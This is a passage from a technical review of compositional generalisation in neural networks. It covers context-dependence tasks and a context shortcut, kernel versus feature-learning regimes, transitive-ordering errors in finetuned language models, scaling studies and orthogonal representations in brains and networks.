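Units with a negative readout have a mirror-image direction, with 3 for dark, 2 for cool and angular, and so on. A network with just one unit of each kind, equally strong, classifies all 54 training trials correctly and all 18 test trials incorrectly.

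On CD-1 and CD-2, the early direction also gives the wrong answer for cool round objects, but some of these objects are in the training set. Their errors stay large while the other errors shrink, so they increasingly determine how the weights change. The network then has to learn how the background determines which feature is relevant.

### Would longer training correct the mistake?

Chizat and Bach's theorem suggests that, under the logistic loss, a network that has found the shortcut on CD-3 would not move to the rule later. By that theorem, feature learning leads to the network with the smallest total of |a|·‖w‖ among those that give every training trial a score of at least 1 in the right direction.

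We can find this network for CD-3 by hand if we assume that each unit has equal weights for all values of the same category. It has two units:

| Unit | Light | Dark | Warm | Cool | Round | Angular | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −1 |

For a cool round object on a light background, the first unit computes 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and the second computes 0, so the network wrongly answers "yes". On a dark background it wrongly answers "no". The total of |a|·‖w‖ is 3.90, compared with 5.66 for the four-unit network that implements the correct rule. Both the early direction and the preference for small weights therefore favour the shortcut.

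This changes once cool round objects appear in training. To keep the two-unit solution on CD-2, the network would have to correct its answers on ten training trials. A unit that responds to a single trial and moves that trial's score from 1 to −1 adds about 3.90 to the total. Ten such units would bring the total to about 43, far more than the rule requires. Shared units are favoured in transitive equivalence for the same reason.

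### Experiments that could test this explanation

The simplest experiment is to record the weights and the held-out accuracy throughout training. If the explanation is right, then in all three versions the hidden units should first line up with the directions calculated above. On CD-1 and CD-2, the networks should get the held-out trials wrong for a while and then recover. Theorists have proved that networks learn simple cues first on simpler tasks, but only such recordings can show whether these networks do too.

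Comparing loss functions would help separate the two parts of the explanation. The early direction is the same for squared error and the logistic loss, but the argument from small weights is much weaker for squared error. The two-unit network outputs 2 for a warm round object on a light background, while squared error requires exactly 1. Extra units can make every output 1 or −1, but they raise the total to 7.80, more than the rule network's 5.66. A compromise between the two networks has a total of about 5.24 and answers the held-out trials correctly, though with a smaller margin. If networks trained with squared error still fail on CD-3, their early direction is the more likely cause.

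Another experiment would return the held-out pairs to the training set one at a time. Networks succeed on CD-2, which holds out four pairs, and fail on CD-3, which holds out nine, so the change lies between those numbers. With eight held-out pairs, the context alone still gives the right answer on 64% of the training trials, compared with 67% on CD-3. If this percentage determines whether networks generalise, they should still fail. But a single cool round object in the training set rules out the majority vote. Correcting the vote separately on both backgrounds would raise the total to 11.7, about twice that of the rule network. Networks should then start to generalise as soon as one pair returns, unless they find a compromise with a lower total.

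Repeating some training trials can also remove the correlation between context and label, without adding any new kind of object. If each cool angular object on a light background and each warm round object on a dark background appears twice in the training set, both backgrounds have equally many "yes" and "no" answers, so context alone does not predict the label. However, repeating a trial does not change which classifier has the largest margin, so the two-unit network remains the preferred solution under the logistic loss. If a network still failed, that would show that the problem is not simply the correlation between context and label.

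### Several cues for the same context

A kernel model can represent the rule in all three versions of the task, so they are poorly suited to showing an advantage of feature learning. In *The role of mixed selectivity and representation learning for compositional generalization*, Lippl (2025) recommends testing the importance of representation learning on tasks that are not conjunction-wise additive. The variant by Lippl and Stachenfeld in which several cues stand for the same context meets this requirement.

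Suppose colour decides the answer on white and yellow backgrounds, and shape decides it on black and navy ones. In training, the colours red and blue and the shapes circle and triangle appear only on white and black. Other colours and shapes appear on all four backgrounds, so a model could still infer from the training data that yellow works like white and navy works like black. The model is then tested on red triangles and blue circles on yellow and navy backgrounds.

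A kernel model cannot do this because it has no value for pairs such as "yellow and red". Its output is a value for the background plus a value for the coloured shape, and the shape's value is the same on every background. The red triangle needs a higher value than the blue circle on yellow, where the triangle is a "yes" and the circle a "no", but a lower one on navy, where the answers are reversed.

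A feature-learning network could solve the variant if it used the same hidden units for white and yellow. Suppose that one unit detects warm colours whenever colour matters, and that it responds with 1 to red on white, orange on white and orange on yellow. If it ignores shape, its weighted sum is one weight for the background, u, plus one for the colour, t:

u(yellow) + t(red) = [u(yellow) + t(orange)] + [u(white) + t(red)] − [u(white) + t(orange)] = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1

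The unit then also responds correctly to red on yellow, a pair it has never received. The preference for small weights should encourage such sharing, as in transitive equivalence, but this is an argument by analogy, not a proof.

Lippl and Stachenfeld do not report training feature-learning networks on this variant. Even if these networks succeeded on it, that would not show that they avoid the context shortcut. In the example above, each background has equally many "yes" and "no" answers, and the white and black backgrounds include cool round objects, so the majority vote fails in training.

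In a related experiment, Chakravarthula, Cole and Ito compared networks with initialisation scales of 0.01 and 3.0 on a context-dependent task called CPRO. They found that feature learning led to generalisation to new combinations of rules. This is encouraging for the harder variant, but its new combinations pair a familiar cue with a familiar feature value, and the network has to infer from other examples that two cues mean the same thing.

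## Do larger vision and language models behave the same way?

The small ReLU networks receive each background, colour and shape through its own input slot. Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained image networks on the same tasks, which have to recognise the components before combining them. The image experiments give more direct evidence about the context shortcut because they include accuracies on the held-out trials.

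### Context dependence with images

The image versions replace each component with a picture. One version uses MNIST digits, with one digit as the context cue and two others as the features. Each digit has its own input channel, much as a colour photograph has separate channels for red, green and blue. The digits either lie on top of one another or sit some number of pixels apart. The other version joins photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of objects.

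A component value is now a whole class of images, so the same combination appears in many different forms. Some classes look more alike than others, which could influence the results. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore ran each experiment ten times, with a new random assignment of classes to components each time.

| Network | Images | Training examples | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (ConvNet) | MNIST | 30,000 | Four convolutional layers, then two fully connected layers |
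| Residual network (ResNet) | CIFAR-10 | 40,000 | Eight blocks of convolutional layers with connections that skip layers |
| Vision Transformer (ViT) | CIFAR-10 | 40,000 | Four attention layers with six heads each |

All three kinds of network scored above chance on CD-1 and CD-2 but did not generalise on CD-3, the same pattern as in the small ReLU networks. When the digits were far enough apart, the ConvNets scored below 50% on CD-3, which suggests a misleading cue, as it did for the existing image models. This cue was probably the context, since the context alone had a large fitted coefficient.

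In most cases, a conjunction-wise additive function explained more than 95% of the variance in the ConvNets' outputs. This is weak evidence, as it was for the small networks, because the regression has so many coefficients. The below-chance accuracy is more informative.

The results also depended on the spacing of the digits. With less space between them, the ConvNets did worse on CD-1 and CD-2, but their accuracy on CD-3 rose from below chance to about 50%, and the context coefficient shrank. A convolutional filter covers a small patch of the image in all channels at once, so it mixes digits that overlap and makes the representation more conjunctive. In the kernel theory, this moves answers to new combinations towards chance, with or without a shortcut, so the rise on CD-3 does not mean that the networks came closer to the rule.

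### The ConvNets were not kernel models

Symbolic addition tests the spacing explanation more directly. For pairs of digits, Lippl and Stachenfeld measured S(1;2), the salience of a single component, in an intermediate layer of the ConvNet. This salience was lower when the digits were closer together, and the networks then underestimated new sums more strongly, as expected from the memorization leak. Adding fully connected layers also worsened the answers for new sums, consistent with the theory. The ResNets and ViTs also gave roughly additive answers that tended to be too small, but with more noise.

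However, the ConvNets' tangent kernel changed during training, so they did not train in the kernel regime. Networks whose tangent kernel had a higher S(1;2) at the start generally shrank the new sums less, but the amount did not match the formula for the leak. The theory therefore predicted the direction of several effects in these networks but not their size.

The ConvNets' results on transitive equivalence, which the kernel models cannot solve, confirm that the ConvNets' features mattered. After 150 passes through 20,000 training examples, the ConvNets did not generalise at all when the two digits overlapped, but they generalised better when the digits were further apart.

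The same architecture can thus learn features that take it beyond the kernel limit on one task and still answer from the context on CD-3, so the shortcut is probably not limited to networks with fixed features. But Lippl and Stachenfeld did not vary the initialisation scale of the image networks, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether stronger or weaker feature learning would change the outcome.

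### Existing representations of simple shapes

The 1,800 image models mentioned earlier test the theory under less favourable conditions. Previous researchers trained them on dSprites, a dataset of small black-and-white figures that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. There are six types of model, with six settings per type and fifty random seeds per setting. All six types are designed to learn a disentangled representation, in which a separate part represents each of these properties.

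Lippl and Stachenfeld measured how compositionally structured the models' representations were by comparing the similarities between images with the closest set of similarities that depends only on shared components. They divided the remaining deviation by the total variance of the similarities, which would give 0 for a compositionally structured representation and about 1 for one with no such structure. The models scored between 0.5 and 0.9, so shared components explained at most half of the variation in similarity.

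This helps explain why S(1;2) did not predict the models' errors in symbolic addition, even though their answers were roughly additive. Salience averages over all pairs of inputs with the same overlap, and this average is not very informative when the similarities within each group vary so much.

Random deviations do less damage than systematic ones. Lippl and Stachenfeld used simulations with random Gaussian vectors to compare a representation dominated by single components with one dominated by pairs. On CD-3, the first scored systematically below chance and the second above chance. On CD-2, both scored above chance. These results match the exact theory's predictions.

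### A ranking plus a memorised part

Cheng and Lippl tested the kernel theory on language models with their version of transitive ordering, in which each of nine items beats the next but item 6 also beats item 4. The test builds on a theorem that splits a kernel model's predictions into a ranking and a memorised part. If r is the rank that the model assigns to an item, its output for items j and k is

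f(j, k) = r(j) − r(k) for a pair that did not occur in training

f(j, k) = m·y + (1 − m)·(r(j) − r(k)) for a training pair, where m = α ÷ (α + λ)

The label y is 1 if j beats k and −1 if k beats j. The factor α, which Cheng and Lippl call the conjunctivity factor, is the same as S(2;2), so it is about 0.15 for one random ReLU layer. The ridge penalty has strength λ, in the same normalised units as before. Without a penalty, m is 1 and the model reproduces every training label, including the exception. With a penalty, the ranking also affects the model's answers to training pairs.

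The table shows the ranks for an exact fit, which come from minimising the squared length of the readout. The ranks of items 6 to 9 are the negatives of those of items 4 to 1, so item 7 has the negative of item 3's rank.

| α | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Output for item 3 against item 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
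| 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

For α = 0.15, the model stores the exception and still ranks item 3 above item 7, but by a small margin. For α = 0.6, which is close to the value for ten random ReLU layers, it ranks them the wrong way round. Comparisons within the first three or the last three items stay correct throughout.

Solving for the point at which items 3 and 7 tie gives a simple condition, which Cheng and Lippl do not state. The model orders the two items correctly if and only if

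3α + 2λ < 1

With α = 0.15, the order is therefore wrong as soon as λ exceeds 0.275.

A strong penalty also causes errors on the training pairs. Item 4 beats item 5 in training but has a lower rank, so the memorised part has to correct the order. As λ grows, m shrinks and the correction becomes too weak. With α = 0.15, the model gets the pairs 4–5 and 5–6 wrong once λ exceeds about 0.98. It never gets the exception wrong, because the ranks also place item 6 above item 4. When λ is between 0.275 and 0.98, the model answers every training pair correctly but still makes a systematic error on a new pair.

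### Errors in finetuned language models

Cheng and Lippl looked for these errors in four open language models with about one to four billion parameters (Llama3.2-1B and 3B, and Qwen3.5-2B and 4B). They finetuned each model, or trained it further, on questions about which of two competitors is likely to win. The competitors were real baseball teams, invented teams or starting hands in Texas Hold'em poker. In a fourth version, the answers about poker hands were the reverse of the truth. The model had to answer yes or no, and its accuracy on a pair is the share of randomly generated hierarchies in which it gave the correct answer the higher probability. They used 100 hierarchies for each kind of team and 50 for each version of poker.

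They used three methods of finetuning:

- Linear probing trains only the final readout, with a penalty for moving away from its initial weights.
- Low-rank adaptation adds small trainable matrices to the layers and leaves the original weights fixed.
- Full finetuning changes all the weights. They applied it only to Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3.5-2B.

On the ordinary task without an exception, the models generalised above chance in most cases. For the sports teams, full finetuning and linear probing gave higher accuracy on items that were further apart in the ranking, an effect also seen in people and animals. Low-rank adaptation did less well, but none of the adaptation ranks tested led to systematic errors.

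With the exception included, however, accuracy stayed broadly above chance within each ordered part of the list but varied widely for comparisons between the two parts and for the pairs in the loop. Some models did well on these, and others fell below 50%. A kernel model also makes its errors on these comparisons and pairs.

As Cheng and Lippl strengthened the penalty in linear probing, accuracy on the training pairs 4–5 and 5–6 fell much faster than on the exception, and the answers for items 3 and 7 eventually became systematically wrong. Accuracy on items 1 and 3, which belong to the same part of the list, also fell but never dropped below chance. The theory predicts all of this, but close agreement is unsurprising because a linear probe is itself a model with fixed features.

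Full finetuning is a stronger test because it can change the features. Cheng and Lippl lengthened the list to eleven items, either by adding one item to each ordered part or by adding two to the loop. Longer ordered parts lowered accuracy more than a longer loop did, as the theory predicts. Finetuning often changes weights very little, which may be why a kernel theory works here. But Cheng and Lippl do not report how much the features changed, and they leave the behaviour of feature-learning networks on this task to future work.

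The theory did not account for low-rank adaptation in detail. Lower ranks often improved accuracy on the training pairs, even though reducing the rank of the added matrices limits how much the model can change, which one might expect to act like a stronger penalty.

Arguably, no answer for items 3 and 7 is strictly correct once the relation contains a loop. Cheng and Lippl therefore examined real poker odds, which also contain loops, since one hand can be the favourite against a second, the second against a third, and the third against the first. They sampled sets of hands that matched the training pairs, including the exception. In most cases, the hand from the earlier part of the list was more likely to beat the one from the later part.

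### Does scale help?

The networks so far were small or trained on narrow tasks, so the failures might disappear with more data or larger models. Redhardt, Akram and Schug tested this in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), using standard multilayer ReLU networks. They generated tasks from a set of M weight matrices, called modules. Each task uses a weighted sum of up to K modules as the hidden layer of a small ReLU network, which computes the targets. The network being trained receives an input and a description of the task, and has to reproduce the target. The test tasks combine modules in ways that did not occur in training.

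Generalisation improved with the number of training tasks and, given enough data, with the size of the network. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. With 16 modules and three components per task, networks explained practically all the variance (R² = 1.00) on new tasks when the task description listed the modules directly or named them in a sentence. When the description contained only example inputs and outputs, R² was 0.97.

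Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network can approximate any such family of tasks with a number of hidden units that grows linearly with M, whereas memorising each task separately would take exponentially many. They could not prove that gradient descent finds such a network. In their experiments, networks generalised better the more accurately a linear readout could recover the modules from their hidden layers. They found a similar correlation in four image generators prompted to draw unusual combinations, such as a panda with melons for eyes.

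Scale helped only when the training tasks covered the modules well. It was particularly important that every module occurred in training and that no group of modules occurred only in combination with each other. If a group is isolated in this way, different rules can produce the same training data, so the right rule can't be identified however much of this data there is. Accuracy dropped noticeably when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were very common.

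### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied the amount of data separately from its variety. They trained a convolutional network, ResNet-50, to name two attributes of an image, such as the colour and identity of a digit. Each attribute had n possible values, and during training each value was paired with only k of the other attribute's n values.

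With n = 3 and k = 1, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones, even with four times as many training images. The design explains much of this gap, because each digit appears in only one colour when k is 1. Colour therefore predicts the digit perfectly in training, and adding more images of the same combinations cannot change that.

With n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy on MNIST digits still fell by about 78% from nearly 100%. The remaining accuracy was below the one third expected from guessing, so the digits' colour probably influenced the answer. A network trained on red 0s and 1s but no red 2s may be less likely to classify a red digit as a 2. In each dataset, accuracy fell much less for at least one attribute.

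More combinations helped far more than more images. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | Features | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Poor at distinguishing the attributes | About chance |
| About 25% to 75% | Distinguish the attributes, but only partly additive | 60% to 80% |
| Above about 75% | Strongly additive | Above 90% on most datasets |

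These figures are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to choose the best point in training. Pretrained models such as CLIP and DINO did better than networks trained from scratch, but they too improved when the final classifier was trained on more combinations.

"Additive" here means that the features of a red circle are the sum of one vector for red and one for circles. If features are additive and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to name both attributes in every new combination. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that generalisation to new combinations also requires this structure, with the vectors of different attributes at right angles.

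That conclusion applies to naming the attributes. On context dependence, a linear readout from purely additive features does no better than one from the input slots, and on CD-3 it gives the majority vote.

### Coverage does not rule out the shortcut

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) also links success to coverage. It defines a form of coverage that one can calculate from the dataset before training, and reports that its predictions hold across architectures and model sizes.

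CD-3 shows why this kind of coverage may not be enough. If we treat the backgrounds, colours and shapes as modules, the training set meets both requirements that Redhardt and colleagues identified, because every module occurs and the two backgrounds connect all the colours and shapes. It also contains three quarters of the feature pairs and every pairing of a background with a feature. Networks still fail because the missing quarter consists of the objects that would contradict the majority vote. If the same number of feature pairs were missing at random, some of these objects would almost certainly remain in the training set.

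A larger model can make better use of such counterexamples. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to predict whether the sum of a list of integers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest integer is odd or even. When the shortcut gave the right answer for 90% of the training examples, a two-layer transformer learned the correct rule in 77% of runs, but a one-layer transformer got stuck on the shortcut. Surprisingly, the two-layer model never learned the rule when the shortcut was right for only half of the examples.

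In that experiment, a tenth of the training examples contradicted the shortcut, but on CD-3 no training trial contradicts the majority vote, so even a larger network would have no training error to push it towards the rule.

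## How do feature-learning networks represent a context that changes the rule?

The four-unit network that would solve CD-3 gives each background its own units, which respond only to the feature that matters there. Feature-learning networks build such units on similar tasks, at least when training covers every combination. Experiments on three of these tasks help explain what the units look like and why they form, but most could not have detected a context shortcut.

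### Compressing the irrelevant feature

Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, trained networks on a task much like context dependence. Each input was an image of a blurred blob at one of five horizontal and five vertical positions, with a cue for context A or B. The network had to predict a reward between −2 and 2, which depended on the blob's horizontal position in context A and its vertical position in context B. All 50 combinations of position and context occurred in both training and testing.

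Flesch and colleagues used a network with 25 pixel inputs, two context inputs, and one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, and trained it to minimise squared error. They set the regime by varying the initial scale of the hidden units' input weights from 0.01 (feature learning) to 3 (kernel regime), with 30 networks at each scale. They kept the initial scale of the readout weights the same.

Networks in both regimes learned the task, but they differed in speed, robustness and hidden representation.

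| | Feature-learning regime | Kernel regime |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning | Slower | Up to 10 times faster |
| Components that explain 95% of the variance | 6 | 9 |
| Components needed for full accuracy | 3 | 8 |
| Accuracy with noise in the input | Higher | Lower |

For the third row, Flesch and colleagues kept only the first few principal components of the hidden responses, which are the directions along which the responses vary most, and passed these to the readout. The feature-learning networks were much less affected by this compression than the kernel-like networks because their main directions of variation were the ones that mattered for the task.

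To describe the hidden representation, they compared the distances between the hidden responses to all 50 inputs with the distances in several idealised arrangements. Let x and y be the blob's horizontal and vertical positions, each from −2 to 2, and let a third coordinate stand for the context.

| Arrangement | Position in context A | Position in context B |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | (x, y, 0) | (x, y, 1) |
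| Orthogonal | (x, 0, 0) | (0, y, 1) |
| Parallel | (x, 0, 0) | (y, 0, 1) |

Two blobs with the same horizontal position, one at the top and one at the bottom, are 4 units apart in both contexts in the grid. In the orthogonal arrangement, they coincide in context A, where vertical position is irrelevant, and are 4 units apart in context B. This arrangement is called orthogonal because the direction that codes horizontal position in context A is at a right angle to the direction that codes vertical position in context B.

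The grid fitted the kernel-regime networks best, as one would expect given that random weights roughly preserve the distances between inputs. The feature-learning networks were best fitted by the orthogonal arrangement. Their hidden layer represented the irrelevant feature only weakly, so that feature could hardly interfere with the answer.

Networks with a larger initial scale of 3 also developed this geometry when Flesch and colleagues added a penalty on squared weights. They also trained a deep convolutional network on images of trees. Under feature learning, its representations were grid-like in the early layers, orthogonal in the middle layers and parallel in the last layers, with the rewards for both contexts along a common direction. In the kernel regime, no layer adapted to the task in this way.

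### How a ReLU can switch features off

The orthogonal arrangement requires the network to ignore x in one context and y in the other. Flesch and colleagues give an explicit set of weights that does this, as part of a model in which inputs arrive over time. Without the time dimension, the hidden units are

h₁ = max(0, x − w·B) and h₂ = max(0, −x − w·B)

h₃ = max(0, y − w·A) and h₄ = max(0, −y − w·A)

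where A and B are 1 in their own context and 0 in the other, x and y lie between −1 and 1, and w is at least 1. The output is h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄. In context A, the term −w pushes h₃ and h₄ to zero whatever y is, and h₁ − h₂ equals x. In context B, the output is y. Each context cue inhibits the units for the feature that does not matter.

Across the hidden units, the weights from the two context cues are then perfectly anticorrelated. In the trained feature-learning networks, they were anticorrelated on average. Up to about 60% of the hidden units responded in only one context, and most of these coded the relevant feature. About 35% of the active units responded in both contexts and added the two features regardless of the cue. These units tended to start with strong positive weights from both cues, so the random starting weights probably determined each unit's role.

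When Flesch and colleagues removed the units active in both contexts, accuracy did not change. Removing the context-specific units lowered it to about 70%, the level a network can reach with a single boundary for both contexts. The errors occurred on inputs where the two features indicate different answers. In the example of coloured shapes, those inputs are the warm angular and cool round objects, and CD-3 holds out the cool round ones. In the kernel regime, the effect did not differ substantially between the two groups of units.

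### The same geometry in people and monkeys

Flesch and colleagues also looked for the orthogonal arrangement in brains. They taught 32 people to decide which trees to plant in two virtual gardens. Leaf density mattered in one garden and branch density in the other, and a coloured frame showed which garden it was. Accuracy rose from 64% before the main training to 88% in the brain scanner.

The orthogonal arrangement best described the activity patterns in parts of the prefrontal, parietal and mid-cingulate cortex. Early visual cortex mainly coded branch density in both gardens. People with a more orthogonal code in the prefrontal, parietal and mid-cingulate regions tended to have decision boundaries closer to the correct ones, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.38.

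These regions needed more components than we would expect from feature-learning networks. They needed 15 to 19 to explain 95% of the variance, compared with nine in early visual cortex. However, two components were enough to detect the orthogonal arrangement.

The monkey data came from an earlier experiment in which two macaques judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Six colours, six directions of motion and two contexts gave 72 conditions, the same as the number of trials in the context-dependence task. In one monkey, the neurons' responses fitted the orthogonal arrangement best, and shifted from a grid-like to an orthogonal code during each trial. In the other monkey, the neurons mostly coded colour, even when the task was to judge motion.

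These findings describe the representation after learning, and different kinds of training could produce the same representation. Flesch and colleagues do not treat the initial weight scale as a model of connections in the brain, and they leave open which of the two regimes generalises better.

### ReLU networks as gated linear networks

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, explain why particular kinds of units emerge during feature learning. Their method translates a ReLU network into a gated deep linear network, whose training is easier to calculate. The translation has five steps:

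1. Write each hidden unit's response as a gate times its weighted sum u. The gate is 1 if u is positive and 0 otherwise, so the product equals max(0, u).
2. Group the units whose gates open for the same training examples. Each group forms a pathway through the network. As long as the gates do not change, a pathway is an ordinary linear network that learns only from the examples that open its gate.
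3. For each pathway, add up target times input over these examples and divide by the size of the whole training set. This gives a table of correlations between inputs and outputs.
4. Split the table into independent patterns by singular value decomposition. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its singular value s measures how strong the link is.
5. Calculate how each pattern grows. If ω is the strength with which the pathway has learned a pattern, and no other pathway interferes, ω changes at a rate proportional to ω·(s − ω·d), where d is the variance of the inputs along the pattern.

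ω starts tiny, grows exponentially, and then levels off at s/d. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so a pattern with twice the singular value takes about half as long. Pathways that feed the same outputs compete in what researchers call a neural race, because the fastest one removes the errors the others would have learned from.

Every ReLU network has a gated counterpart, but the counterpart is useful only if it has few pathways. The calculation also assumes that the weights align with the patterns early in training. This tends to happen in networks with small initial weights, so the theory covers feature learning but not the kernel regime.

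A version of XOR with four training points shows how the race works. The first two inputs are each 1 or −1, and the label is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. The third input is Δ times the label, so its sign matches the label whenever Δ is positive.

A network could have one pathway for each class. Averaging over the two points of a class cancels the first two inputs and leaves only the third, so s = Δ/2. The network could also have one pathway for each point. No inputs cancel then, so s is a quarter of the point's length, or √(2 + Δ²)/4.

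| Δ | s with one pathway per class | s with one pathway per point | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | One per point |
| 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 | Tie |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | One per class |

The two arrangements learn equally fast at Δ = √(2/3). Jarvis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden units on this task, and the loss followed the curve of the faster arrangement across the range of Δ. Below √(2/3), the networks learned a nonlinear boundary because it was faster to learn, even though the third input alone would have been enough.

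### Why units serve several contexts

The main task of Jarvis and colleagues has eight items and three contexts. The network receives one item and one context, each in its own input slot, and must output the item's properties. Some properties apply in every context and others in only one. The ReLU network had one hidden layer of 700 units and an initialisation scale of 10⁻⁷. It trained on every item in every context, using a squared-error loss.

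The trained network matched a gated network with four pathways. One pathway was always active, and each of the other three was active in two of the three contexts. No hidden unit was specific to a single context, so the network did not have the separate module for each context that an engineer would probably build.

A simplified hand calculation, which is not in the paper, may explain why this arrangement learns fastest. We assume each item has one property that applies in all contexts and one property specific to each context. We consider only the item's own input slot and add up its targets over the contexts in which a group of units is active. For units active in contexts 1 and 2, the shared property adds up to 2 and the properties specific to those contexts add up to 1 each. The group's initial growth rate is proportional to the length of the vector of these sums, √(4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 2.45.

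| Units active in | Relative growth rate at first | After the always-active units have learned the averages |
|---|---|---|
| One context | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| Two contexts | 2.45 | 0.82 |
| All three contexts | 3.46 | 0 |

The always-active units learn fastest in the first stage, and they learn each property's average over the contexts. This makes the output correct for the shared property. For each of the other properties, the output is 1/3 in every context, which leaves an error of 2/3 in the right context and −1/3 in the other two. Units for one context and units for two contexts would reduce these errors at the same rate, but by then the units for two contexts have grown much larger, so they correct the errors first.

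Units that are each active in two or more contexts can together produce an output in only one. For the property that applies in context 1, three groups contribute 1/3 each: the always-active units, the units for contexts 1 and 2, and the units for contexts 1 and 3. The units for contexts 2 and 3 contribute −2/3. In context 1, the active groups add up to 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1. In context 2, they add up to 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = 0. Because the output depends on this sum, losing one group would cause errors in more than one context.

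Neuroscientists call units that respond to combinations of variables mixed-selective. Random hidden units in the kernel regime are mixed-selective, but they combine variables without any structure. In the networks of Jarvis and colleagues, the mixture has a structure that follows from the task. Mixed-selective units can still form an orthogonal code, because mixed selectivity is a property of single units and orthogonality is a property of the whole layer.

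Jarvis and colleagues prove part of their result. Removing an input or an output from a pathway can never increase its largest singular value. On this task, removing examples from the always-active pathway also lowers that value, so the always-active pathway is the fastest possible. They compared the remaining options by simulation and found that pathways for two contexts outperformed those for one. When they trained all kinds together, the single-context pathways stayed inactive.

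Their argument also limits which gates a hidden unit can have, but this step appears to leave a gap. With two items and two contexts, they show that a unit cannot be active only for item 1 in context 2 and item 2 in context 1. The proof uses the same kind of contradiction that keeps kernel models from solving transitive equivalence. It does not exclude a unit that is active in three of the four cases, such as one with weights of 2 and 0 for the items and 1 and −1 for the contexts. The near-perfect match between the predicted and actual loss curves is therefore stronger evidence than the claim that no other gated network could match them.

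Each context-dependent pathway was active in all contexts but one, both with four contexts and with five. The simplified calculation also favours units with this pattern. If the pattern holds for two contexts, some units should be active in both and others in only one, and these are the two groups that Flesch and colleagues found. The apparent contradiction between the two results may therefore arise only because the tasks have different numbers of contexts.

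The preference for reuse persisted with a second hidden layer. All first-layer units were active on every example, and the second layer again had one always-active pathway and three pathways that were each active in two contexts. The timing varied between runs because the weights did not always line up with the same patterns early in training.

### New combinations of rules

Neither of these experiments tested new combinations. Chakravarthula, Cole and Ito tested them in *Task Representational Dynamics For Compositional Generalization During Context-Dependent Cognitive Tasks* (2026) with CPRO (Concrete Permuted Rules), a task that psychologists developed for people. Each context combines a logical rule, a sensory rule and a motor rule. An instruction might be to press a certain button if both stimuli are red. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial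 neural networks* (2022) used a task with 64 contexts of this kind, whereas most earlier neuroscience experiments had about ten or fewer.

Chakravarthula and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process inputs in sequence and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. The networks' accuracy on compositional generalisation ranged from 38% to 90%, depending on the initialisation. The researchers argue that the feature-learning networks generalised because they coordinated their activity across the phases of a trial, whereas the kernel-regime networks did not.

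They then measured how many dimensions of the hidden activity coded the stimuli, the context and the response at each point in a trial. While the stimuli arrived, the feature-learning networks used many dimensions for the stimuli and few for the context. The number of dimensions for the response rose after the first stimulus, when the answer may already be clear. For example, if the rule is to judge whether both stimuli are red, and the first is green, the second no longer matters. These separate measurements were related to generalisation accuracy from early in the trial, but the overall number of dimensions was related to it only shortly before the response.

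Using few dimensions for the context would make sense if the networks reused the same code for a rule in different combinations. A network with almost random features would tend to give each combination its own pattern, which would be of little use for a new combination.

A kernel model would probably fail this test even without a shortcut. The correct response depends jointly on the stimuli and all three rules, and a kernel model learns no value for a full combination of stimuli and rules that did not occur in training. CPRO is therefore a good test of whether a network can learn reusable features, but a network can fail it without being misled by a cue.

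### Why CD-3 gives a different picture

An experiment can reveal a context shortcut only if the context alone predicts the answer to some extent in training and the test includes cases where that prediction is wrong.

| Experiment | Held out | Does context predict the answer in training? | Could it reveal a context shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch and colleagues | Nothing | No, both contexts have the same rewards | No |
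| Jarvis and colleagues | Nothing | Partly, and validly | No |
| Chakravarthula and colleagues | Combinations of rules | Depends on how training balances the responses for each rule | Only if a rule predicts responses in training and misleads in the test |
| Lippl and Stachenfeld, CD-3 | 9 of 36 feature pairs | Yes, on two thirds of the trials | Yes |

In Jarvis and colleagues' task, the context indicates which group of properties can apply, so a network that uses the context directly follows part of the true rule. In the blob task, the average reward is zero in both contexts, so a network that answered from the context alone would gain nothing, whether or not it learned features. The advantage Flesch and colleagues found for feature learning concerns noise and compression on familiar combinations.

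The units' different growth rates also suggest why CD-3 leads to a different solution. The table shows how fast three kinds of hidden unit with a positive readout initially grow from tiny weights, for coloured shapes on light and dark backgrounds. The rates were calculated by hand for input weights of fixed total length.

| What the unit does | Complete task, 72 trials | CD-3, 54 trials |
|---|---|---|
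| Detects warm colours on a light background | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Adds colour and shape, ignores the background | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Adds colour, shape and background | 0.20 | 0.35 |

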